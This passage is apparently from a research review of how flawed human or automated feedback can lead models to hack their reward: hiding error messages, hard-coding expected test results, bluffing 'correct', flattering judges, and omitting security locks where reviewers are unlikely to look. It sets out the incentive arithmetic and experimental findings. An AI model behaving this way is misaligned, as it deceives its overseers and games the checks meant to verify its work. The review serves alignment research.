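In one of their examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. It can skip CUDA, try to install it with error messages visible, or try with them suppressed. The agent loses 5 points for a visible failure, 6 for a hidden one, and none for skipping. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A rater who considers the two equally likely will value the silent log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible error message. The agent therefore learns to hide errors. Hiding them scores better as long as the rater, seeing a silent log, puts the probability *p* of a hidden failure below about 83% (6*p* < 5).

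A more suspicious rater creates the opposite problem. At 90% suspicion, the rater scores a silent log at −5.4, even when the agent has only skipped the installation. Lang and colleagues simulated this with an installation that had a 10% chance of success, so the best choice was to skip it. The agent tried anyway and left the errors visible, because the rater scored a visible failure higher than a silent log. The agent's behaviour changes abruptly because the rater's suspicion crosses 83%, not because the agent's ability to predict the rater changes.

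These agents didn't have any such ability either. The researchers fitted a reward model to the choices of a simulated rater, then used a standard algorithm to calculate the best action in each situation. The resulting policies hid errors without representing a rater, so they were hacking their reward but not playing the training game. Misleading behaviour and an incentive to mislead are therefore not enough to show that a model understands its raters. It would be stronger evidence if a model stopped hiding errors as soon as it learned that raters could see the full log. Experiments on reward-seeking are designed to measure this kind of change.

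The theorem also doesn't establish how much a policy will inflate its performance, or whether real training gets close to the optimum. It assumes that raters calculate expected values, which people don't do reliably. The problem would disappear if raters knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, since they would then expect hidden errors as often as they occurred. A less demanding remedy is to fit the reward model in a way that accounts for what raters can see. This correction led to the right policy in three of four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one.

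### Whether models come to want reward

Alex Turner's thesis that reward is not the optimization target directly challenges premise 4. Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this doesn't make the model want reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing trash and bins at that moment, so the reward strengthens its habits of finding and moving trash. If it later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because no earlier reward strengthened thoughts about the button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about trash.

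Training selects for models that get a lot of reward. Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as trash ending up in bins, or accurate summaries if raters judge them correctly.

Carlsmith agrees that the training method doesn't determine which goals a model will have, but he thinks that goals close to reward deserve extra weight. If a model is driven by curiosity, for example, developers can put it in situations where following its curiosity leads to poor results, and penalize it. A model that aims at reward would still do well in those situations. This argument is weaker for a goal such as accuracy, which developers are trying to encourage, because training would penalize it only when raters make mistakes.

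Other replies concern how models learn. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's thesis, one participant objects that the thesis fails even for the simple training algorithms Turner had in mind, because of meta-learning, in which training gives a model a learning procedure of its own that may pursue reward. A response to *Physics of RL* argues that a habit that helps with only one task gets reinforced only there, while working out what the grader wants can help with all tasks. Training on diverse tasks could then favour the more general habit, if what a model learns on one task carries over to others.

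In 2022 Turner expected a model to start reinforcement learning without any concept of reward. But language models read about reward during pretraining, and he now accepts that training could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce models that reliably choose getting reward over finishing the task when they can do only one. He also warns against treating reward hacking as evidence of this preference, because a model that writes the expected test results directly into its code may simply have found an unintended way to finish the task.

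High scores can't settle this disagreement. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that a model could do very well in training whether it seeks reward, has many context-dependent habits, as Turner pictures, or pursues an arbitrary long-term goal, so the same reason supports all three predictions.

### Harmful aims that never pay

A commenter on Cotra's post accepted that flawed feedback would teach Alex to hide its failures, but doubted that this would lead to a takeover. Many terrible actions never earn reward in training, such as hurting people, torturing kittens or taking power away from the raters. Rules against these actions are simple and training enforces them consistently, so the commenter expected them to become a major part of Alex's motivation, which a takeover would then conflict with.

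Cotra agreed that training would not directly reward anything like killing people, and that the bad behaviour it did reward would be subtle. She worried that training would favour playing the game over being honest and friendly whenever the two conflicted. She expected a drive towards reward to overrule more specific drives, because it is a more reliable guide to what gets rewarded. The commenter replied that honesty and friendliness consist of many separate aims, and that Alex might learn some of them wrongly, such as when to tell people unwelcome facts, but still learn firmly not to hurt anyone.

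They also disagreed about how often thinking about reward would help a model. The commenter thought that a model that already knew how to please people would gain very little from it, except in rare cases such as operator errors. Cotra answered that in nearly every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being slightly less than fully forthright. For example, it could cover up small faults or appeal to a rater's political views.

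The commenter found this convincing but asked what training would do with these small advantages. A model might learn a separate habit for each one, or it might find them all by reasoning about reward. Even if it reasoned about reward, training might not replace its other motives, because a model that already performs well doesn't always switch to a better strategy. Reward could then become one motive among several and gain influence gradually.

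## Rater errors and the size of the incentive to exploit them

Cotra and her commenter disagreed about how much a model would gain by thinking about its reward. The gain depends on how often raters are wrong and on whether their errors are regular enough for the model to tell when they occur (premise 1).

### What an error is worth

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program is secure, and raters mark each answer right or wrong. The model can answer every question correctly, but the raters are mistaken about a share *e* of them. A model that always gives the correct answer scores 1 − *e*, while one that always gives the answer the raters believe scores 1, so exploiting the raters' errors can raise the score by at most *e*.

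On any single question, a wrong answer pays only if the raters are more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the model answers wrongly on a share *r* of the questions that the raters get wrong (its hit rate) and on a share *f* of those they get right (its false-alarm rate). Each hit gains a point and each false alarm loses one, so compared with telling the truth the model gains

$$e\,r - (1-e)\,f$$

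With raters who are wrong 10% of the time, the results look like this:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong answers that pay off | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 57% | +1.5 points |
| 60% | 10% | 40% | −3 points |
| 90% | 1% | 91% | +8.1 points |

The model in the middle row correctly predicts the raters' verdict on 87% of questions, but it would do better to assume that the raters are always right, because they are right on 90%. The rarer the raters' errors, the more precisely a model must predict them to gain from exploiting them. When the raters are wrong 10% of the time, its hit rate must be more than nine times its false-alarm rate. If they were wrong only 1% of the time, that ratio would have to exceed 99.

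In the banking example, leaving out a protection gained the model 1 point if reviewers missed the flaw and lost it 6 if they noticed, so the omission raised its expected score only if the chance of reviewers missing the flaw was above 6/7. In general, when success gains *a* points and failure loses *b*, the chance of success must exceed *b*/(*a* + *b*). Heavier penalties raise this threshold, but they don't remove the incentive to exploit a rater error that the model can predict with certainty.

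The incentive depends on how rater errors are distributed across questions as well as on the overall error rate. If raters have a 10% chance of error on every question, a wrong answer has a 90% chance of being rejected, so the model gains nothing by giving one. If they are wrong 80% of the time on one-eighth of the questions and never on the rest, the overall error rate is still 10%, but a model that recognizes the difficult questions can raise its approval rate by 7.5 percentage points. It can gain the full 10 points only if raters are always wrong on some questions and never on the rest.

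### Random errors and regular ones

Neural networks can learn from very unreliable labels if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. At the highest ratio, their best network still reached 91% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. At that ratio, an image of a 3 carries the label "3" about 11 times in 101 and each other label about 10 times. The random labels roughly cancel out, leaving a small surplus of correct ones for the network to learn from. More noise means the network needs more data to find this surplus. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random ones for each, and 10,000 when there were 50.

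Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors with a pattern, such as false labels assigned mostly to the digits that a network confuses most easily. With 20 unreliable labels for each correct one, accuracy hardly changed until the most common false label was about as common as the correct one.

Turner and Wentworth disagreed about what this meant for item 20 of MIRI's list, which says that raters make regular, predictable errors. Turner counted the result as evidence against item 20, because calling many ones "seven", though not most of them, is a regular, easily described error, yet accuracy didn't suffer as such errors became more common. Wentworth answered that item 20 concerns cases where the raters' most common answer is wrong, and that the experiment left these out. By his reading of the chart, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the false label became as common as the correct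 one. He expected it to fall almost to zero once the false label became more common than the correct one.

Wentworth thought accuracy had stayed high until then because of how the test was scored. If 20% of images of the digit one are labeled "seven", a network may learn to give "seven" a probability of 20%, but the test counts only its most likely answer. This explanation is incomplete because, according to another reply, accuracy on a harder set of photographs fell as random labels increased, even though the correct label was always the most common.

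Wentworth is right about what the experiment covered. Rolnick and colleagues never made a false label more common than the correct one, and the errors they introduced depended on the digit but not on the particular image. A human rater, by contrast, may consistently misjudge only certain programs or summaries. Turner is right that regular errors can do little harm, as long as raters get each kind of case right more often than not. The incentive calculation has the same threshold of one half. An experiment with digits can't show how many kinds of case raters usually get wrong, and Wentworth himself thought the experiment had little relevance either way.

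The same distinction applies to reward models. If raters pick the worse of two answers 20% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices still scores the better answer about 1.4 points higher. If a shared blind spot makes them pick the worse answer 80% of the time, the model scores the worse answer about 1.4 points higher.

### Students that copy their supervisor's mistakes

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied errors that depend on the question, as a rater's would. They trained a small language model on correct answers and used it to label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model (the supervisor) stands in for human raters, and the large model (the student) stands in for a future AI more capable than its raters.

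They measured how far the student got beyond its supervisor:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers. A result of 1 means that the faulty labels did no harm, and 0 means that the student is no more accurate than its supervisor.

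Students almost always did better than their supervisors. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. But students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

Wentworth estimated from the charts how much of the remaining error came from copying the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, the supervisor was right about 60% of the time. The student agreed with about 90% of those correct answers, so it got the other 10% wrong, or about 6% of all questions. It also agreed with about 70% of the supervisor's wrong answers, which adds 28%. On this estimate, 28 of the student's 34 points of error came from copying. Turner replied that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. Another participant objected that a student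 can share a mistake without copying it, because some questions are hard for both models.

The charts support Turner's trend, which surprised Burns and colleagues because larger models have more capacity to imitate. They also show copying, since students often agreed with their supervisors considerably more often than the supervisors were right. Wentworth's figure of 28 points is less certain. It is based on an agreement rate of 70%, a middle value from a range that depends on the student's size. A rate of 50% would give 20 points, and 90% would give 36. The 28 points also include questions that the student would have got wrong anyway. If the same model made 10% errors after training on correct answers, the faulty labels would account for 24 of the 34 points of error. That is still most of the error, so copying could be the main problem even though larger students copied less.

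It is unclear whether this trend would continue with human raters. Burns and colleagues suspect that their students were bad at imitating smaller models, and that human mistakes may be much easier to imitate for a model trained on a vast amount of human writing. They therefore created several sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they quickly learned to reproduce errors that fell on the longest questions.

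In the most extreme version, every question ended with a sentence giving the supervisor's answer, so the student could simply copy it. The average gap recovered dropped to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. This is good evidence that feedback works less well when the supervisor is easier to predict, because the questions and the student's abilities were the same and only the supervisor's predictability had changed. It is weaker evidence about whether the failure is sudden, because the researchers compared a few kinds of error and didn't make one supervisor gradually more predictable.

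Students can also learn to disagree with their supervisors if they are rewarded for confidence in their own answers, even where those contradict the labels. When Burns and colleagues tried this with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. But when the question contained the supervisor's answer, the same method recovered less than 5% of the gap on average.

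*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can outperform its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A strong model that copies its teacher exactly therefore does no better than the teacher.

### How often raters and reward models are wrong

To measure *e*, researchers need a standard of correctness that is better than the raters. Agreement between raters is easier to measure. If every comparison had a correct answer and raters made mistakes independently, the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's raters would mean that each was wrong about 16% of the time. But raters with the same blind spot agree on wrong answers, so high agreement doesn't rule out the kind of error that a model could exploit.

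Low agreement doesn't always mean random error either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages, using the same rubric. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores have little in common. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rubric's criteria, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most.

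The three psychiatrists' disagreements followed a pattern, with consistent gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different clinical outlooks, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural background. Averaging their scores produces a compromise between these outlooks and doesn't bring the result closer to a correct answer. There may be no single correct rating, so it is unclear what *e* would mean here. A model could still benefit from predicting which psychiatrist would judge a response and writing it to suit that person. With only three raters, the study is weak evidence of how common such divisions are.

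Reward models add errors of their own. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while changing as little else as possible. Reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the resulting pairs, and on more than half of those that tested vagueness or jargon. Three commercial language models used as judges preferred the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

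Some of these errors seem to come from slight tendencies in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that a reward model can easily learn as a rule. Across the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences but at +0.36 with those of a reward model. More training on corrected examples reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

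The researchers designed these pairs to expose weaknesses, so 39.4% is not an estimate of *e* for ordinary answers. But the errors are certainly regular, as premise 1 requires, and simple enough that a model can exploit them just by habitually writing longer or vaguer answers.

### Which errors damage training

Several experiments from 2026 start with a perfect verifier and introduce known errors, so researchers can compare the training score with the truth. Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two language models to add and subtract decimals (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026). With an accurate verifier, the models improved from about 20% correct answers to 90%.

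Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. This fits earlier theory, summarized by Egashira and colleagues, that a model can still learn the task perfectly if the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If the verifier is equally unreliable about both, the condition is again that it is wrong less than half the time.

Systematically rejecting correct answers also did little lasting harm. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both then learned the arithmetic.

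Consistently accepting the same kinds of wrong answers was much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every answer soon passed, so further training did little to improve the models. Accepting any answer that contained "Certainly" also stopped progress early, but it did less damage than accepting any answer that contained "python", because "Certainly" usually appeared in sound answers. The "python" rule destroyed performance because the models started writing imitation Python code and making up its output.

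The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict how much its errors would harm training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted by allowing only those on one side of the correct answer. It then made fewer errors at the start, but training ended with worse results, probably because the models learned to aim too high or too low.

Some rater errors help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that can write an excellent answer worth 1 point, a mediocre one worth 0.8, or bad ones worth −1. If the model starts out writing the mediocre answer much more often than the excellent one, training reinforces the mediocre answer so quickly that the excellent one becomes rarer, and progress can stall for a very long time. A grader that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this. The proof covers only a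 simplified model with a single prompt, but the paper's experiments showed a similar effect in language models that had to satisfy two formatting rules. Partial credit for following one rule sometimes taught a model only the easier rule, while credit only for following both taught it both.

Other errors make almost no difference because they concern answers the model hardly ever writes. An error that is harmless for one model could still matter for a later one that writes different answers, though whether the later model would find the error during training is a separate question.

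A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to its usefulness. Shang and colleagues compared 13 reward models and found that the correlation between accuracy and the improvement they produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy usually became a better guide when the researchers ignored mistakes where the worse answer scored below the language model's average, since training generally doesn't reinforce such answers. Giving less weight to answers the language model rarely writes didn't consistently help, so errors on rare answers were not the main cause of the weak correlation in these tests.

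#### Errors that many tasks share

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) investigated why training amplifies some errors and suppresses others. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one specific wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate constant.

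Reinforcement learning typically compares an answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. Suppose the verifier accepts a share *V* of all answers. An accepted answer then scores 1 − *V* above average, and a rejected one scores *V* below. If the network gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every problem, and a share *u* of the problems accept it, the average push on that answer is

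$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

This simplified version of Li and colleagues' result assumes that learning carries over equally between all the problems. If the wrong answer passes on a quarter of the problems, training reinforces it while fewer than a quarter of all answers pass, and suppresses it once more than a quarter do.

The experiments showed the same pattern. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted ones. After training with a common algorithm, this share fell by about 10 percentage points when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, but rose by about 66 points when the same wrong answer was accepted on all of them. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that learning could not carry over between problems, the difference between the two cases largely disappeared.

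In the banking example, if reviewers overlook missing locks in every program, training would teach the model to leave locks out even if it had no information about the reviewers. If they overlook them in only one unusual kind of program, penalties on other programs would tend to suppress the habit. To exploit that narrower error, the model would have to predict precisely where reviewers won't notice missing locks, as the incentive calculation requires, and leave them out only there. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found weaker suppression when the network already gave its wrong answers mostly on the problems where those answers were accepted.

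The number of errors in a verifier is therefore a poor guide to which ones developers should fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors. Removing the error that all the problems shared led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing scattered errors led to 90.9%. When the network learned in larger steps, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. But the size of the steps also affected whether training amplified or suppressed an error, and the network had only about 100,000 parameters. The researchers haven't tested language models and offer their explanation as a hypothesis for them.

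#### Errors that the training record doesn't reveal

Developers may not notice this from the scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides accepted answers into correct ones and errors. If the verifier accepts a share *p* of all answers, and a share *q* of those are errors, the model is correct *p*(1 − *q*) of the time. Training raises *p*, but correctness falls if *q* rises fast enough. In the paper's simulations, correctness rose when errors began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they began as 50%.

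Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect these errors from the training record alone. Only the verifier's verdict affects training, so the prompts, answers and scores would look the same whether every accepted answer was correct or many were wrong, and more data from the same verifier wouldn't help. The proof assumes that developers have no other information about what a correct answer looks like, but in practice they can often recognize some errors by reading the answers.

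They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers independently checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers were correct. They had taught the model to copy the hint beforehand, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a known shortcut but not how a model would find one.

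## What would make the switch sharp

As a model learns to predict its raters, its incentive to exploit their errors can grow smoothly. For premise 5 to hold, something must turn this smooth growth into an abrupt change in behaviour.

### Three meanings of "sharp"

The switch could be sharp as models get larger. Developers might train models of different sizes in the same way and find that the small ones do the task, while those above a certain size game their raters. Tests on small models would then be a poor guide to how larger ones behave.

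The switch could also be sharp within a single training run, with behaviour changing over a few steps (updates to the model's weights). Developers who noticed could go back to a copy of the model saved before the change. Or the change could be gradual but look sudden to developers, if it happens in situations that nobody checks until later.

A switch that is sharp in one sense may not be sharp in the others. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment with a fake reward for using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering learned to use the word sooner than models that didn't, but both ended up using it in nearly every answer. A comparison halfway through would have shown a large difference between the two kinds of model, even though they differed mainly in how fast they learned. How sudden a change seems also depends on how often the model is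 tested. A developer who tests every ten steps would see a rise over 100 steps as gradual, while one who tests only the finished model would see it as sudden.

### One insight or many separate tricks

Suppose the bank's reviewers have 50 blind spots, each affecting a different 1% of programs. If the model discovers one every 100 steps, the share of programs that exploit the reviewers rises one point at a time over 5,000 steps, even if the model goes from ignoring each blind spot to fully exploiting it in a single step. But perhaps 30 of the blind spots exist because reviewers run every program with only one user at a time. A model that works this out can leave protections out of withdrawals, bookings and password changes all at once, and the share jumps by 30 points.

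Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use the same arithmetic to explain why language models improve smoothly overall but sometimes gain particular abilities suddenly. They propose that networks learn skills in discrete chunks, starting with those they need most often. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the error that remains as

$$\text{loss} \approx \sum_{i \text{ not yet learned}} p_i$$

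where *p*<sub>i</sub> is how often skill *i* is needed. If a few skills are needed often and a great many only rarely, the sum falls smoothly even though each term disappears at once. There is some evidence of this in real models. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

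The corresponding sum for blind spots includes only those the model has learned to exploit. It jumps if one blind spot is very common or if many share a cause.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model can discover different biases in its evaluator at very different times. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against an AI judge, giving the judge one known bias in each run. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting a preference for certain words around step 116, for a particular format around step 301, and for self-praise around step 478. It never exploited a preference for blessings. If one judge had all four biases, and learning to exploit one didn't help the model exploit the others, total exploitation would rise in stages about 180 steps apart.

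Most of these habits spread quickly once they had started, but the format did not, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When told to use the format, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other habits. Even a model that could predict all its raters' errors might therefore exploit them one by one, as it acquired the necessary skills.

Other experiments found tricks that spread from task to task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports on 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In one setting, models could see some of the tests and pass them by writing the expected results into the code. At first, this hard-coding was much rarer than honest mistakes that happened to pass the visible tests, but it eventually dominated. Hard-coding works wherever tests are visible, while a faulty algorithm for one problem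 is of little use on another. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training amplifies errors shared by many tasks.

But hard-coding is a habit that a model can apply everywhere without knowing anything about its grader. These experiments support the idea that a shared trick can spread quickly. They don't establish that understanding a rater better gives a model many different tricks at once.

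### Competition between strategies

Gaming can also take over abruptly when the reward for it grows steadily. Divide a model's possible outputs into honest ones and ones that game the rater, and let *p* be the share that game the rater before reinforcement learning. Suppose every honest output scores *s* and every gaming output scores *s* + *D*, so that *D* is the reward advantage of gaming. Under the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, the odds of gaming after training are

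$$\frac{p\,e^{(s+D)/\beta}}{(1-p)\,e^{s/\beta}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{D/\beta}$$

The log-odds of gaming rise linearly with *D*, but the share of gaming outputs follows an S-shaped curve. For example, if a model starts out gaming its rater one time in a million, the share is about 2% when *D*/β is 10, 55% when it is 14, and 98% when it is 18.

Take the banking example, with the same scores as before, and suppose the model's strategy is to leave out locks where it expects reviewers to miss the flaw. Let this strategy have a starting share of one in a million, set β to 0.05, and change only how often the model's expectation is right:

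| How often reviewers miss the flaw, as expected | Reward advantage *D* | *D*/β | Share of programs using the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 6 | 0.04% |
| 93% | 0.5 | 10 | 2% |
| 96% | 0.7 | 14 | 55% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 18 | 98% |

This invented case largely fits premise 5. The model's predictions improve steadily, but almost all of the change in its behaviour happens as their accuracy rises from 93% to 99%, and this requires no change in its aims.

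The result depends heavily on β. If β is 0.5, even perfect predictions leave the strategy's share below one in 100,000. If there is no penalty, as in some recent training recipes, the best policy switches completely as soon as accuracy passes 86%, though training may take a long time to find it.

Raising a strategy's share from 10% to 90% takes an increase of about 4.4 in *D*/β, whatever its starting share. A strategy that starts out rarer takes over later but no faster, and it seems more sudden only because its share stays low for longer first.

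Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its outputs were hacks. The time to reach that point also varied between runs with identical settings.

#### A race between honest work and bluffing

An answer's share of a model's outputs can follow an S-shaped curve during training even if the incentive stays the same. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives how strongly a common training algorithm pushes a model towards one of two answers. The push is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*) times the difference in average reward between the answers, where *h* is one answer's share of the outputs. When an answer makes up 1% of the outputs, the push is only about a twenty-fifth as strong as when it makes up half. The answer with the higher average reward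 therefore spreads slowly at first and fastest when the two are equally common.

In their experiments, a model chooses between honest work and a bluff. For example, it must judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it gets a reward only if a checker confirms the failure. The answer "correct" is always rewarded, so giving it for a buggy program is a bluff.

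The main experiments used a logic task with the same structure. When an honest attempt initially earned 80% as much reward on average as a bluff, honesty collapsed in both runs. At 93% it survived in one run of two, and at 95% in all four. A small difference in reward thus decided whether the model ended up honest, because honest attempts improve with practice. Honesty recovers if the model improves enough for attempts to earn more than bluffs before bluffs crowd them out. Otherwise the model stops practising and honesty collapses for good. In a control that rewarded attempts at random, so that improvement did not increase the reward, honesty collapsed in all nine runs below the break-even point.

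*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also found that the reward for honest work matters. Two small models solved programming problems properly for a while before they returned to hacking. They returned to it sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. With easier problems, one of the two never returned to it. Gaming can therefore become more advantageous even if the model gets no better at predicting its grader, because honest work has become less rewarding, for instance when tasks get harder.

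### Thresholds in ability

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provide the best-known evidence that models can abruptly start gaming their reward as they become more capable. They trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for these environments and compared the reward each agent earned with its performance on the true objective.

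The researchers mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In separate tests they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. As networks grew, true performance fell for five of the nine reward functions. They observed a "phase transition" in four of these cases, three in traffic and one in pandemic policy, where the agent's behaviour changed in kind and its true performance dropped sharply.

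In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car merging onto a highway. The true objective was to keep commutes short, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and never merged, which kept the average speed high because the far more numerous cars on the highway did not have to slow down.

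The pandemic agent's reward counted health and the economy but not political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it would have been unpopular.

Developers might not notice such a change in time. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

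These results show that a steady increase in network size can produce a sudden change of strategy. They are weaker evidence for premise 5. The agents used no language and were small, with fewer than 50 hidden units in some of the trusted networks. Their rewards came from fixed formulas instead of raters, so they exploited them without predicting anyone's judgement. The paper also identifies phase transitions from the shape of the results and the change in behaviour, without a numerical test for how sharp a drop must be to count as one.

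#### Later results with language models

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) made a similar comparison with language models in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models to write programs and scored the programs with an incomplete set of tests that could be tricked in three ways. One trick was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. By the end of training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated on 8% of tasks, the 7-billion model on 48%, and the 14-billion model on 65%.

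Beigi and colleagues call this pattern threshold-like, but the figures also fit a steady rise. Cheating increased by about 18 points for each doubling in size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and by 17 points from 7 to 14 billion. Three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. All the models also had the same training budget, so the smallest might have cheated more if it had trained longer.

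The SimHack experiments give another reason to doubt a general size threshold. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacking would become dominant in a model with 4 billion. The predictions were typically off by about 11%. That accuracy would be surprising if the larger model hacked for reasons that did not apply to the smaller one.

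More capable models can also game their graders less. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents on tests they can see and tests they can't. Almost all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones had a smaller drop on the hidden tests. These were finished models that differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a single model becomes more capable while training on a flawed reward. Bottman and Oblomkov ran a closer test. At one reward level, the model stayed honest in none of three runs, but it stayed honest in all three once extra training had made it better at the task. Ability raises the returns to honest work as well as to gaming, and a threshold can mark the point where honest work becomes the more rewarding of the two.

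### Gradual change out of sight

A model's aims could shift slowly while its visible behaviour stays good. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre describes how training might select for this. A model will sometimes misrepresent its work by accident. Raters penalize the cases they catch and reward the ones they miss, so over time the model gets better at misrepresenting its work without being caught, while the raters see mostly good work at every stage.

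Suppose the bank's model becomes steadily less careful with code that it expects nobody to review, until it leaves out 90% of the locks in such code. A reviewer checks everything the model writes in training, so its scores don't reveal the change. When the bank deploys the model and stops reviewing most of its code, security seems to collapse suddenly, but only because the bank's procedures changed abruptly.

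Beigi and colleagues observed a milder version of this. When their 14-billion-parameter model was cheating on about 40% of tasks, they replaced the flawed tests with a complete set, and cheating fell to 3%. But when asked, the model could still explain almost as well as before why the flawed tests would accept programs that cheated. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and within 22 steps the model was cheating on a quarter of tasks again. Reaching that level had originally taken 164 steps.

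The model kept an ability that no longer increased its reward, and there is no sign that it was deliberately waiting to use it again. The result for developers could still be much the same as if it had been, because a model that behaves well under a repaired grader may not need to relearn how to exploit a similar flaw elsewhere.

The same questions could also reveal trouble early. Some versions of the model cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks but could already explain in detail how to exploit the tests. Twenty training steps later, they cheated on 37%. Versions that started out cheating on 15–30% of tasks but explained the exploits less well had reached only 25% by then. The visible cheating therefore increased more suddenly than the model's knowledge of how to cheat.

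### Smooth change that looks abrupt

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so researchers can't predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these abilities appear suddenly only because the tests give no partial credit.

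If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *a*, and errors are independent, it gets all *L* digits right with probability

$$a^{L}$$

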